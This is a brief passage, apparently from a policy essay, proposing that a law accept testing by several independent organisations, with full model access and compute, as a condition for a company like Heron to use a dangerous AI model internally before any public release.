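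If a model's main danger is misuse, a law could accept thorough testing by several independent organisations in place of public release. The testers would need the unrestricted version and enough computing power to see how it performs in the company's own research. Heron's 50 researchers could start work while the model was still too dangerous to sell, but only after people outside the company had examined it.
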